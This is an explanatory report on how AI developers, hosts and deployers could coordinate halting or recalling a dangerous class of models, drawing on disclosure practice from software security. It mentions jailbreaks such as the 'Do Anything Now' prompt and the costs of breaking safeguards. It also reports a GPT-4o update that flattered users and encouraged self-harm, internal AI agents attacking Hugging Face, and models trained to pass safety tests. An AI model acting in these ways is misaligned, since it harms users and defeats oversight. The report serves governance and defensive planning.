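# How many independent AI developers could halt or recall a dangerous class of models

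## What would have to be stopped, and who can stop it

In a coordinated halt, all the separate organisations that train, run or distribute a dangerous AI model, or a group of such models, stop doing so, either temporarily or permanently. When a model exists only on one company's machines, that company can switch it off. But many capable models have also been copied onto machines belonging to other companies, universities and individuals in many countries, and the company that made the model cannot see most of these copies. How quickly such a model could go out of use depends on who holds the copies, who can reach the holders, and whether the holders cooperate.

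### Weights, copies and derivatives

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training while the model takes in vast amounts of text. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with the weights, some software and enough chips can run the finished model, and a copy of the weights works as well as the original.

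The weights of a hosted model stay on servers run by its developer or by a cloud company the developer has authorised. Users send the model requests over the internet and never have a copy of the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", although the developer usually keeps the training data and training code private.

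*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* (2026) lists what a model's host can do when something goes wrong: monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards or discontinue the model. The host can do none of these things to a copy that someone else has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025, outside testers found that an updated version of its hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. The company could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

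Many users also change the models they download. They make new models, called derivatives, by training the original further, merging it with other models, compressing it to run on cheaper machines, or training another model to imitate its outputs. Nobody knows exactly how many derivatives a popular model has. The Chinese company Alibaba said that its more than 460 open Qwen models had over 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its own site, in a report quoted by Constellation Research, and the number was growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. Both counts probably miss derivatives kept on private machines.

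Organisations can play three roles. The developer trains the model. The host, such as a download site or cloud company, stores the model or runs it for others. The deployer builds it into a product or service. One company can play all three roles, and anyone who modifies an open-weight model and publishes the result also becomes a developer.

Few developers make the most capable models. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, identified 33 publicly known models from twelve developers whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. The list stops in mid-2025, so the total is higher now. There are far more deployers. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, 88% of organisations had adopted AI. Someone could probably arrange a halt with a few dozen telephone calls if only the leading developers had to act. If deployers had to act too,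 whoever called the halt would not know most of the people they needed to reach.

### Two routes from training to use

Suppose an insurer chooses a hosted model to answer its customers' questions. The developer trains the model on thousands of chips in a data centre. It keeps the weights on its own servers and lets a cloud company run a second, guarded copy. The insurer opens an account with the cloud company and receives an access key, a string of characters that its software sends with each request. It connects the model to the chat window on its website. When a customer types a question, the insurer's software passes it to the cloud company, whose servers run the model and return the answer.

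A control point is a place where someone can stop a model from being obtained or run, and this route has many. The owner of the data centre can end the training run before the model is finished. Later, the developer can take the model off its own servers and tell the cloud company to do the same. The cloud company can cancel the insurer's key or close its account, and the insurer can turn off the chat window. The developer's control point is the most powerful because it cuts off every customer at once. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it withdrew its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users after an order from the US government.

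Now suppose the insurer wants to keep customers' data in the building, so it chooses an open-weight model. The developer trains the model as before and uploads the weights to a download site. A small software firm downloads them, compresses the model to fit on cheaper chips, and uploads the result under a new name. An engineer at the insurer downloads this version and installs it on the insurer's own server. The developer now has no key to cancel and no way of telling that the insurer uses its model, and the insurer may not know whose model it is using.

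On this route most of the control points come early. The developer can decide not to publish the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that step. The download site can remove the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but adds that motivated ones can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Once the model is in the basement, only the insurer's staff can readily switch it off. Anyone else has to persuade them, compel them, or get control of the chips.

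Many businesses could use open weights without downloading them, because a cloud company can download them once and sell access. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that he expected Databricks and other large platforms to do this with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Each host can cut off its own customers by cancelling their accounts and keys, but the developer can do this only for customers of its own service. If one host drops the model, its customers can go to another.

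In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) sees the same difficulty in AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks by themselves. Control over an agent is divided among the model, the cloud service, the deployer and the user, so stopping it at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

### What a halt covers

A halt in training ends work on models that are not yet finished. It involves relatively few parties, since few organisations have enough chips to train a leading model, but it leaves every released model running. A halt in use stops people from running a model: hosts shut down the servers and deployers disconnect their products. The weights survive, so the model can return to service the next day. A recall is a halt applied to a model already released, and it requires others to stop using the copies they hold and, where possible, to delete them. A developer can halt the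 use of a model that runs only on its own servers without anyone's help. In a recall it depends on what the other holders do. (Proposals for a global "off switch", such as that of Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would cover both training and use.)

Whoever calls the halt also has to say which models it applies to. A model class is a set of models handled the same way in a halt, and it can be defined by a shared origin, capability or flaw.

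A class defined by shared origin might be one Qwen release and every model derived from it. This definition is easy to state, and a deployer who knows where its model came from can tell at once whether the halt applies. But the class will include some derivatives that are too small or too specialised to do the harm, and it will miss a rival's model that has the same dangerous skill but wasn't built from that release.

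Defining the class by a shared capability, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks unaided, matches the danger more closely. It also covers competing developers whose models have nothing else in common, and each can argue that its own model is not capable enough to count. Testing every model takes time, so a regulator may prefer a stand-in such as the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, but it is not always clear which models exceed that threshold. Epoch AI listed 33 models above it and another 22 that it believed were below it but could not rule out. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimated the computation from a model's test scores. For models whose true figures it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

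A shared flaw might be wording that switches off the safeguards in several models. Related models often share such flaws. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few base models support a large share of applications, an unresolved flaw in one of them can make many applications fail together. Unrelated models may also share a flaw if their developers trained them in similar ways. A halt prompted by a shared flaw can end once the flaw is repaired. The developer of a hosted model installs the fix once for all users, but each holder of an open-weight model must choose to install it, and some will not.

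### The steps of a halt

One person can stop an escalator by pressing a red button. Perez uses this as the simplest case of a stop because the hazard is visible and anyone present may act. A coordinated halt of AI models divides the same work into steps that different organisations carry out.

1. Detect: a developer's tester, an outside researcher or a victim finds evidence that a model is dangerous.
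2. Decide: someone with the authority to do so judges that the evidence is good enough, defines the model class and calls the halt.
3. Warn: the message reaches the hosts and deployers who have to act, if possible before it reaches people who would exploit the danger.
4. Locate: each of them finds out where it has the model, including derivatives under other names. The insurer has to discover what is in its basement.
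5. Stop: hosts cancel keys and remove downloads, and operators shut the model down.
6. Confirm: someone checks that the model is off and stays off.
7. Restart: someone decides when use may resume and on what conditions, or makes the halt permanent.

These steps may not happen in order. A cloud company may well switch a model off within minutes of a warning, while a hospital is still working out whether it has the model. Lawmakers have given some of these steps little thought. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found none with a complete account of how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

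### Residual exposure

Some use of the model will go on after the call. Residual exposure is a measure of how much: each operator's share of use multiplied by the time that operator takes to stop. An operator here is anyone who runs the model, whether a cloud company with a million customers or the insurer with its one server. Over a period of T hours after the call,

E(T) = Σ sᵢ × min(tᵢ, T)

where sᵢ is operator i's share of all use just before the halt and tᵢ is the number of hours that operator takes to stop. The smaller of tᵢ and T goes into the sum, so an operator who never stops counts for the whole period and no more. The unit is the share-hour: one share-hour equals one hour of all the model's normal use.

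In an invented example, operators with 90% of use stop after 4 hours and operators with the other 10% never stop. Over 30 days (720 hours), the first group contributes 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 share-hours, meaning hours multiplied by share of use, and the second contributes 0.1 × 720 = 72. The second group accounts for about 95% of the total, which is 75.6 share-hours, compared with 720 if nobody had stopped.

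With these numbers, speeding up the cooperative operators gains very little. If they all stopped instantly, the total would fall only from 75.6 to 72 share-hours. Moving one more percentage point of use into their group, which stops after 4 hours, would save about 7.2 share-hours, twice as much. But if the danger is a matter of hours, as in an attack already under way, the speed of the cooperative operators matters more than the stragglers. Over the first day, the cooperative operators contribute 3.6 share-hours and the stragglers 2.4, and the two groups draw level only after 36 hours.

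The formula assumes that each operator's share stays fixed, which is optimistic. Customers whose host has cut them off may move to a copy that still runs, which would increase the 10%.

An operator's share of use also doesn't show how much danger it poses. Most of the 90% may be insurers and schools doing nothing harmful. A criminal group that accounts for 0.1% of use and never stops adds 0.72 share-hours over the 30 days, less than 1% of the total, but it could be the whole reason for the halt. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and modifying such models takes a lot of computing power and skill. They also point out that one such actor can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. Weighting each operator's share by the harm that operator might do would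 give a better measure, but the weights would be guesses.

The sum also excludes anything that happens before the call. All of the use continues while the people in charge weigh the evidence, so each hour adds one share-hour. A decision that takes three days therefore adds 72 share-hours, as much as the operators who never stop contribute in a month.

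## Deciding that a class of models is dangerous

Delay is harmful, but so is acting on weak evidence, because customers lose a tool they rely on and may take the next warning less seriously. Whoever calls a halt has to decide how much evidence to require.

Evidence that a class of models is dangerous may come from a test before release, from a researcher who bypasses a released model's safeguards, or from harm that has already happened. In June 2026, the US government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face. The developer, an outside auditor or a government may judge whether the models are dangerous, and they may disagree, as Anthropic and the US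 government did over Fable 5.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a plan for all the leading developers to halt when one company's model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping someone develop a biological weapon. The developer of that model stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and withholds related research so that nobody else can quickly build the same thing.

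The other developers then learn of the failure from the first developer, a public announcement or a third party, and pause their own similar models. During the pause, the first developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the danger threshold that triggered the pause, so a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

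The proposal doesn't specify the danger threshold or which models count as "similar". The threshold should be high because a pause is disruptive, but not so high that it misses a truly dangerous model. Similarity could be judged by architecture, size, training data or computation. Until someone defines it, a rival developer cannot tell whether the pause applies to its own model.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who judges the tests and what happens to a company that ignores the result.

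| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Contract among developers | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties | The developers together |
| Contracts with one shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
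| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

The voluntary version is the easiest to adopt, but Alaga and Schuett like it least because a single developer that continues may be enough to cause severe harm. Under a contract, a company can still continue and pay the penalty, and contracts among competitors may break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising, but developers could lose billions of dollars in revenue because of that auditor's judgment. A law would secure the most compliance, but it would take time to pass, and companies might lobby to weaken it.

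Other weaknesses affect every version. Developers can train a model to pass the tests without making it safe. A leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and one that has fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Developers who keep improving their methods with small models could make a sudden leap when the pause ends. Nobody can restrict access to an open-weight model after its release, so Alaga and Schuett ask participants not to publish the weights of frontier models. Alibaba and Moonshot AI could hardly agree to that without changing how they do business.

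Alaga and Schuett had no trial of the scheme to draw on, and they say their case rests on plausibility. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". It is much harder to agree on what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind set up an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. A member could use this agreement to warn the others about a dangerous class of models, but each would still have to decide for itself whether to pause.

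### What company policies promise

Many developers have written their own policies for deciding when a model is dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The policies all set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protective measures.

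According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), firms set thresholds at which a model's cyber capabilities may call for further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. Crossing a threshold therefore does not necessarily halt a model. The Forum adds that it can be difficult to set these thresholds and to tell whether a model has reached them.

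Developers have weakened their firmest promises to stop. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause training if it could not implement the required safeguards. In February 2026 the company adopted a third version that dropped this unilateral commitment, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the world could become less safe. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 already allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies' decisions to stop therefore depend partly on what their rivals do, a problem that a coordinated halt is supposed to solve.

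### Scoring a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and some jailbreaks matter far more than others. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days as universal, because people could add it to almost any question and get an answer the model would otherwise have refused. A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few prompts. So a government can learn little from a report that someone has broken a model's safeguards unless it also knows how widely the jailbreak works.

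After the June withdrawal, Anthropic said that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four criteria. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available. Breadth is how many offensive tasks the jailbreak works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

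In a draft that followed within days, Anthropic turned these into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If a jailbreak gives no capability gain, assessors assign CJS-0. Otherwise they score each criterion and add up the results. The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if they think it understates the danger but cannot lower.

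Suppose someone publicly posts a prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks. The prompt gets the top score for discoverability because it is public, and a high score for breadth because it works on many tasks. It also scores high on ease of weaponisation if an attacker can simply paste it in, and on capability gain if the answers would speed up an expert's work. Anthropic rates this example CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic gives CJS-0 to a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials, which adds nothing to what anyone can look up.

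The score also depends on the date. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used logging tool Log4j, became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a jailbroken model that found the flaw then, when no other tool could, would give attackers a serious gain. Finding it today would score zero because every scanner detects it.

This moving baseline works better for judging one model than for judging a class. If five companies' models can all find the same dangerous flaws, each adds nothing to what the other four offer, so a jailbreak of any one of them could score CJS-0. Yet withdrawing all five might take the ability away from most attackers. To judge the class, assessors would have to compare it with the tools that would remain if all its models were withdrawn. The scale is also of limited use for open-weight models, because people who hold the weights can train the safeguards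 out and don't need a jailbreak.

By late 2026 the shared standard for rating jailbreaks was still a proposal. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system in the style of CVSS, the scale that security teams use for software flaws. The system rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A high score need not lead to a halt. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" at once, which could fall well short of withdrawing the model.

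Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, so some evidence may never reach an assessor. Hiscott and colleagues reported in August that the US government has a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies instead publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and attach required safeguards to each level.

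### A trigger that needs no judgement

US stock exchanges avoid arguing about evidence during a crisis by setting the conditions for a trading halt in advance. If the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all the exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Late in the afternoon, only the 20% rule applies. The 7% rule stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The exchanges didn't have to decide whether the selling was justified or worry that a rival would stay open.

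Because everyone knows the trigger, traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it and push the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a theory of it in 1994. It may have happened in China in January 2016, when a new circuit breaker closed the stock markets early on two days in one week and regulators then suspended the rule. Research on other markets has given mixed results. March 2020 is a poor test because three of the four halts came within minutes of the market opening, when traders had had little time to sell.

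A public trigger for AI models could also set off a rush. If an open-weight model's score were approaching the threshold, anyone who wanted to keep the model would download it that day.

Several kinds of threshold could replace the share index. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes thresholds based on capability, the estimated likelihood or severity of harm, computing power, and possible scenarios. The EU's AI Act uses the computing power spent on training as a stand-in for danger, but that figure doesn't change after training, so it cannot reflect a danger that someone discovers later.

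Several organisations now publish measurements of safeguards, which can change after release. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, one attempt has a 5.7% chance of breaking the safeguards against helping with chemical weapons in Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, and a 1.4% chance in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of success after 12 tries at the first model or 50 at the second. A threshold would have to allow for how many tries an attacker can make before someone closes the account.

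In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI instead estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested four models under identical conditions. Breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost less than about $14,000. A threshold of $1,000, for example, would have classed only Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as dangerous.

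Neither figure would be enough alone, because a weak model with no safeguards would do badly on both and harm nobody. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is even less suitable because it also measures whether models answer harmless requests, and excessive caution is no reason to halt a model. A sensible trigger would combine a test of dangerous capability with the cost of breaking the safeguards. It would still rely on occasional tests by one organisation, whereas a share index reflects a constant stream of trades, and developers would have a strong incentive to train for the test. Such a trigger could reasonably start an urgent investigation, but it would be weak grounds for a recall unless the recall would do little harm compared with the harm it was meant to prevent.

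### The cost of a false alarm

Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the harm it would do, r the share of that harm a halt would prevent, and C the cost of the halt. Halting pays when

p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (r × L).

Suppose a halt causes losses of 10 and the danger, if real, would do harm of 1,000 in the same units. If the halt prevents 90% of the harm, it is worthwhile once p, the probability that the danger is real, exceeds 10 / 900, or about 1.1%. At that threshold about 89 of every 90 halts would be false alarms, but the policy would still break even because 90 halts would cause losses of 900 and the one that met a real danger would prevent harm of 900. If the halt prevents only 20% of the harm, the threshold rises to 10 / 200, or 5%, so a less effective halt needs stronger evidence of danger.

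The earlier example of residual exposure, in which operators with 10% of use never stopped, gives an r of about 0.9 over 30 days if harm is proportional to use. If most of the harm would come from a criminal group among those operators, r could be close to zero. Recalls of open-weight models are especially likely to leave such groups still using the model. Withholding the weights before they are public can prevent nearly all the harm, so evidence that would justify delaying a release may be too weak to justify a recall a month later.

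All of these numbers are open to dispute, and L may be the hardest to estimate. If the harm were 100 rather than 1,000, the two thresholds would be 11% and 50%.

A false alarm can also do more harm than C. Alaga and Schuett worry that unnecessary pauses would have a "boy who cried wolf" effect. Operators who have shut down for nothing may ignore the next call, which lowers r. If r fell from 0.9 to 0.2, the next halt would need a probability more than four times as high to be worth calling.

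Some drawbacks continue after the model returns. Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

A shorter halt costs less, but it may also prevent less harm, so it does not necessarily need less evidence. If costs and harm both build up evenly, cutting a halt from 30 days to one divides both C and r by 30, and the threshold stays the same. A short halt is easier to justify when the first hours are the most dangerous, or when a day of testing could show whether the danger is real.

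### Drawing the class too widely or too narrowly

The choice of class changes both C and r. If a halt covers one model and its rivals have the same dangerous skill, attackers can switch to a rival, so r is low. If other models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic maintained, withdrawing Fable 5 alone prevented little. Halting every large model leaves attackers fewer alternatives, but it also takes away tools that posed no danger from schools, hospitals and software firms.

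The table gives invented figures for three ways of drawing the class, again with L = 1,000.

| Models covered | C | r | Halt pays if p exceeds | Net gain if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10 | 0.2 | 5% | 10 |
| Four models with the dangerous skill | 20 | 0.8 | 2.5% | 60 |
| Every large model | 60 | 0.9 | 6.7% | 30 |

With p at 10%, all three halts are worthwhile, but the middle one has the largest net benefit. Extending it to every large model would cost another 40 and prevent at most another 100 of harm, so the extension is worthwhile only if p exceeds 40%. Whoever calls the halt should therefore weigh the costs and benefits of including each added group of models, as well as those of the halt as a whole.

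The widest class may give worse results than the table suggests, because developers who believe their models are harmless will contest the order or comply slowly, which will lower r. Defining the middle class also takes time, because someone must test enough models to find the four that belong in it, and every model stays in use during the testing.

A halt can also extend beyond its intended limits because nobody can enforce them. The US order of June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

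## Warning many organisations before the public knows

After someone calls a halt, the warning to hosts and deployers can also reach people who would exploit the danger. Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a researcher finds a security flaw in a widely used program, every company that ships the program needs time to fix the flaw, and attackers who learn of it can exploit it in the meantime.

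### From private report to publication

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means privately telling those who can fix a flaw about it before telling the public. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies handle such reports, describes the process and the roles in it in a manual, the *CVD Guide*. The finder discovers the flaw, and the reporter, often the same person, tells the vendor that makes or maintains the software. The vendor writes a repair, called a patch, and deployers install it. A coordinator can help all of them, for example when the reporter gets no answer or the flaw affects many vendors.

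When CERT/CC receives a report of a flaw, its analysts try to verify it and decide whether to help. They may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or they have no time. If they accept it, they contact the vendor and plan a date for publication. Until then everyone involved keeps the flaw secret, under an embargo that typically lasts 45 days. The embargo period starts when CERT/CC first tries to contact the vendor, so a vendor cannot keep the flaw secret forever by ignoring the message.

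Ideally, the patch and the description of the flaw come out on the same day. From then on, attackers can work out what the patch repairs and target computers that don't have it yet.

If several vendors share a flaw, they have to release their patches together, since the first patch would show attackers the flaw in everyone else's products. Older guidance mostly assumed one reporter and one vendor, according to Security Magazine. FIRST, an association of security response teams, covered cases with more parties in *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). According to HackerOne's summary, the guidelines advise organisations to build relationships before they need them, use a coordinator where appropriate, and respond quickly if the news gets out early. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists early publication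 among the usual problems, along with vendors who stop answering and cases that involve too many vendors.

### Kaminsky, Meltdown and React2Shell

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into computers' numerical addresses. An attacker could send a DNS server a forged answer to direct its users to a fake bank website. To do this, the attacker had to guess a number between 0 and 65,535 that the server attached to each question. Servers store answers, so a failed guess normally meant a long wait before the next attempt. Kaminsky found that asking about made-up names, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com, allowed unlimited attempts.

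Sixteen experts met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March to plan a response. On 8 July, 99 days later, Microsoft, Cisco, Sun and other vendors released patches together. The patches made servers also vary the port from which they sent each question, so a forger had to guess two numbers instead of one. This multiplied the possible combinations by up to about 64,000 without revealing Kaminsky's trick.

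Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate until he gave a talk in August. The secret lasted 13 days. On 21 July the researcher Thomas Dullien published a largely correct guess, and a security firm that Kaminsky had briefed accidentally posted a draft article confirming it. Working attack code was public two days later. By then, about half of the people who tested their servers on Kaminsky's website still had the flaw.

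The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre was much longer. These processor flaws let one program read another's secrets, which was especially serious for cloud companies whose customers share machines. Google told Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers, is developed in public. Outsiders noticed programmers rushing through a large change that would slow computers down, and in late December an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why his company's processors didn't need it. The Register, a technology news site, reported the flaw on 2 January, and Google published the details the next day, six days early.

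Large cloud companies had months to prepare. Smaller ones, including DigitalOcean and Linode, learned much of what they knew from the news and set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do. Intel had told large customers such as Lenovo but not the US government. CERT/CC also learned of the flaws from public reports. It first advised replacing the processor, which hardly anyone could do, but soon advised installing updates instead.

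React2Shell, a flaw in the web-building toolkit React, let an attacker run programs on a website's server without logging in. According to Miggo's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Lachlan Davidson reported it to Meta on 29 November 2025, and the patches came out on 3 December. CyberScoop says that staff at Vercel, which maintains a popular framework built on React, began coordinating with major cloud providers within hours of Davidson's report.

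Some of these providers run filters that inspect traffic on its way to a website and block known attacks. They had filters for React2Shell ready when the flaw became public. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes rules that blocked the attack by default for both paying and free customers. Davidson's site, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, credits this work with protecting vulnerable websites from the moment of publication. The owners of those websites did not need to know about the flaw in advance.

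The filters gave defenders only a little time. Amazon saw groups linked to China trying to exploit the flaw within hours of publication, although on 4 December Rapid7 (2025) knew of no verified public attack code and thought broad exploitation had not yet begun. Public attack code appeared on 5 December. Attackers then got past some filters by putting junk data in front of the attack, which pushed it beyond the part of the request that the filter inspected. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes one Japanese victim that several attackers broke into within a short time. Attackers have since become faster, and by August 2026 they could use AI to write an exploit for a new flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

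### How many organisations to warn

Each additional organisation that receives a warning can prepare, but it can also leak. If each of n organisations has a chance q of leaking before publication, and they leak independently, the secret survives with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, there is a 90% chance that none of them leaks it among 10 organisations, 61% among 50 and 13% among 200. Even if nobody leaks it, someone else may discover the same thing. Several research teams independently found the Meltdown processor flaw in 2017.

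Suppose that an operator responsible for a share s of a model's use would need h hours to stop if it heard the news with everyone else, but could stop at once if it had time to prepare. Let D be the extra exposure that an early leak would cause. Warning that operator in advance is worthwhile, roughly, if

s × h > q × D.

Suppose a host accounts for 5% of use and needs 48 hours to act. Warning it saves 0.05 × 48 = 2.4 share-hours (share of use multiplied by hours). If a leak would add 100 share-hours, a 1% risk of one adds an average of 1 share-hour, so the coordinator should warn the host. Warning an insurer that accounts for 0.01% of use and also needs 48 hours saves less than 0.005 share-hours, so the coordinator should leave it out.

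The same calculation would leave out a thousand such insurers, although together they account for 10% of use. Smaller cloud companies were in a similar position before Meltdown became public. Warning them all individually would almost certainly leak the secret, so the coordinator does better to warn a company that can act on their behalf, as Cloudflare did for its customers. In a halt of AI models, a cloud host could disable a model for thousands of customers in this way, but not for an insurer that runs the model on its own computers.

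A coordinator can also announce that something is coming without saying what. On 25 October 2022, the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, announced that they would release a critical fix on 1 November. They did not describe the flaw, but organisations had a week to find out where they used the affected version. The maintainers downgraded the flaw from critical to high when they released the fix. Advance notice like this would be risky for an open-weight model, because the model's name alone would tell people what to download.

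### Reporting flaws and capabilities in AI models

A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several AI models has to do most of the coordinator's work alone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. The systems run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each cover only that company's own products. It found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could well have the same flaw. Reporting forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and someone who wants to warn five companies may have to fill in five different forms. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, which a coordinator would need to know before setting an embargo.

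*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a shared centre for coordinating such reports. FLARE-AI is a working tool that does part of that job. The reporter fills in one form, with six required fields, and names the affected models. The software then suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases to notify, and sends the report to those the reporter selects. By default, it keeps no central store of reports, so attackers cannot steal a collection of unrepaired flaws from it.

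FLARE-AI doesn't yet trace flaws that pass from a model to its derivatives, which Longpre and colleagues leave for future work. They consulted 49 experts, mainly at North American and European organisations. The developers represented included Meta and Nvidia but not Alibaba or Moonshot AI, though a recall might well have to cover their models. The researchers also haven't measured whether the tool gets warnings to developers faster.

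A dangerous capability differs from a flaw because the model may be working exactly as its developer intended. After interviewing 66 experts, Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed a warning system for such capabilities in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). Finders would report evidence of a capability to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to "defenders", such as government agencies, AI companies, providers of computing power and firms that make DNA to order, giving them as much time as possible to respond before the public heard.

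In one scenario, a developer finds partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure by itself. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency responsible for civilian cyber defence. CISA checks the result while the developer guards the model more closely. The government and developer then use the model to find and repair weak points in power grids and other systems. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

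The defenders in this example prepare for the capability to spread, and nobody switches a model off. The same channel could carry a call for a halt, but that call would have to reach many more hosts and deployers. Those who discover a dangerous capability also have reasons to keep quiet. Companies fear that the government will leak their secrets, and prompting a model into revealing nuclear secrets might be illegal. O'Brien and colleagues hoped to build on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

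### The channels that exist

Several organisations could already help pass on a warning. The Frontier Model Forum has an information-sharing agreement, but neither Alibaba nor Moonshot AI signed it. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, modelled on the centres that banks and electricity companies use to warn one another about attacks.

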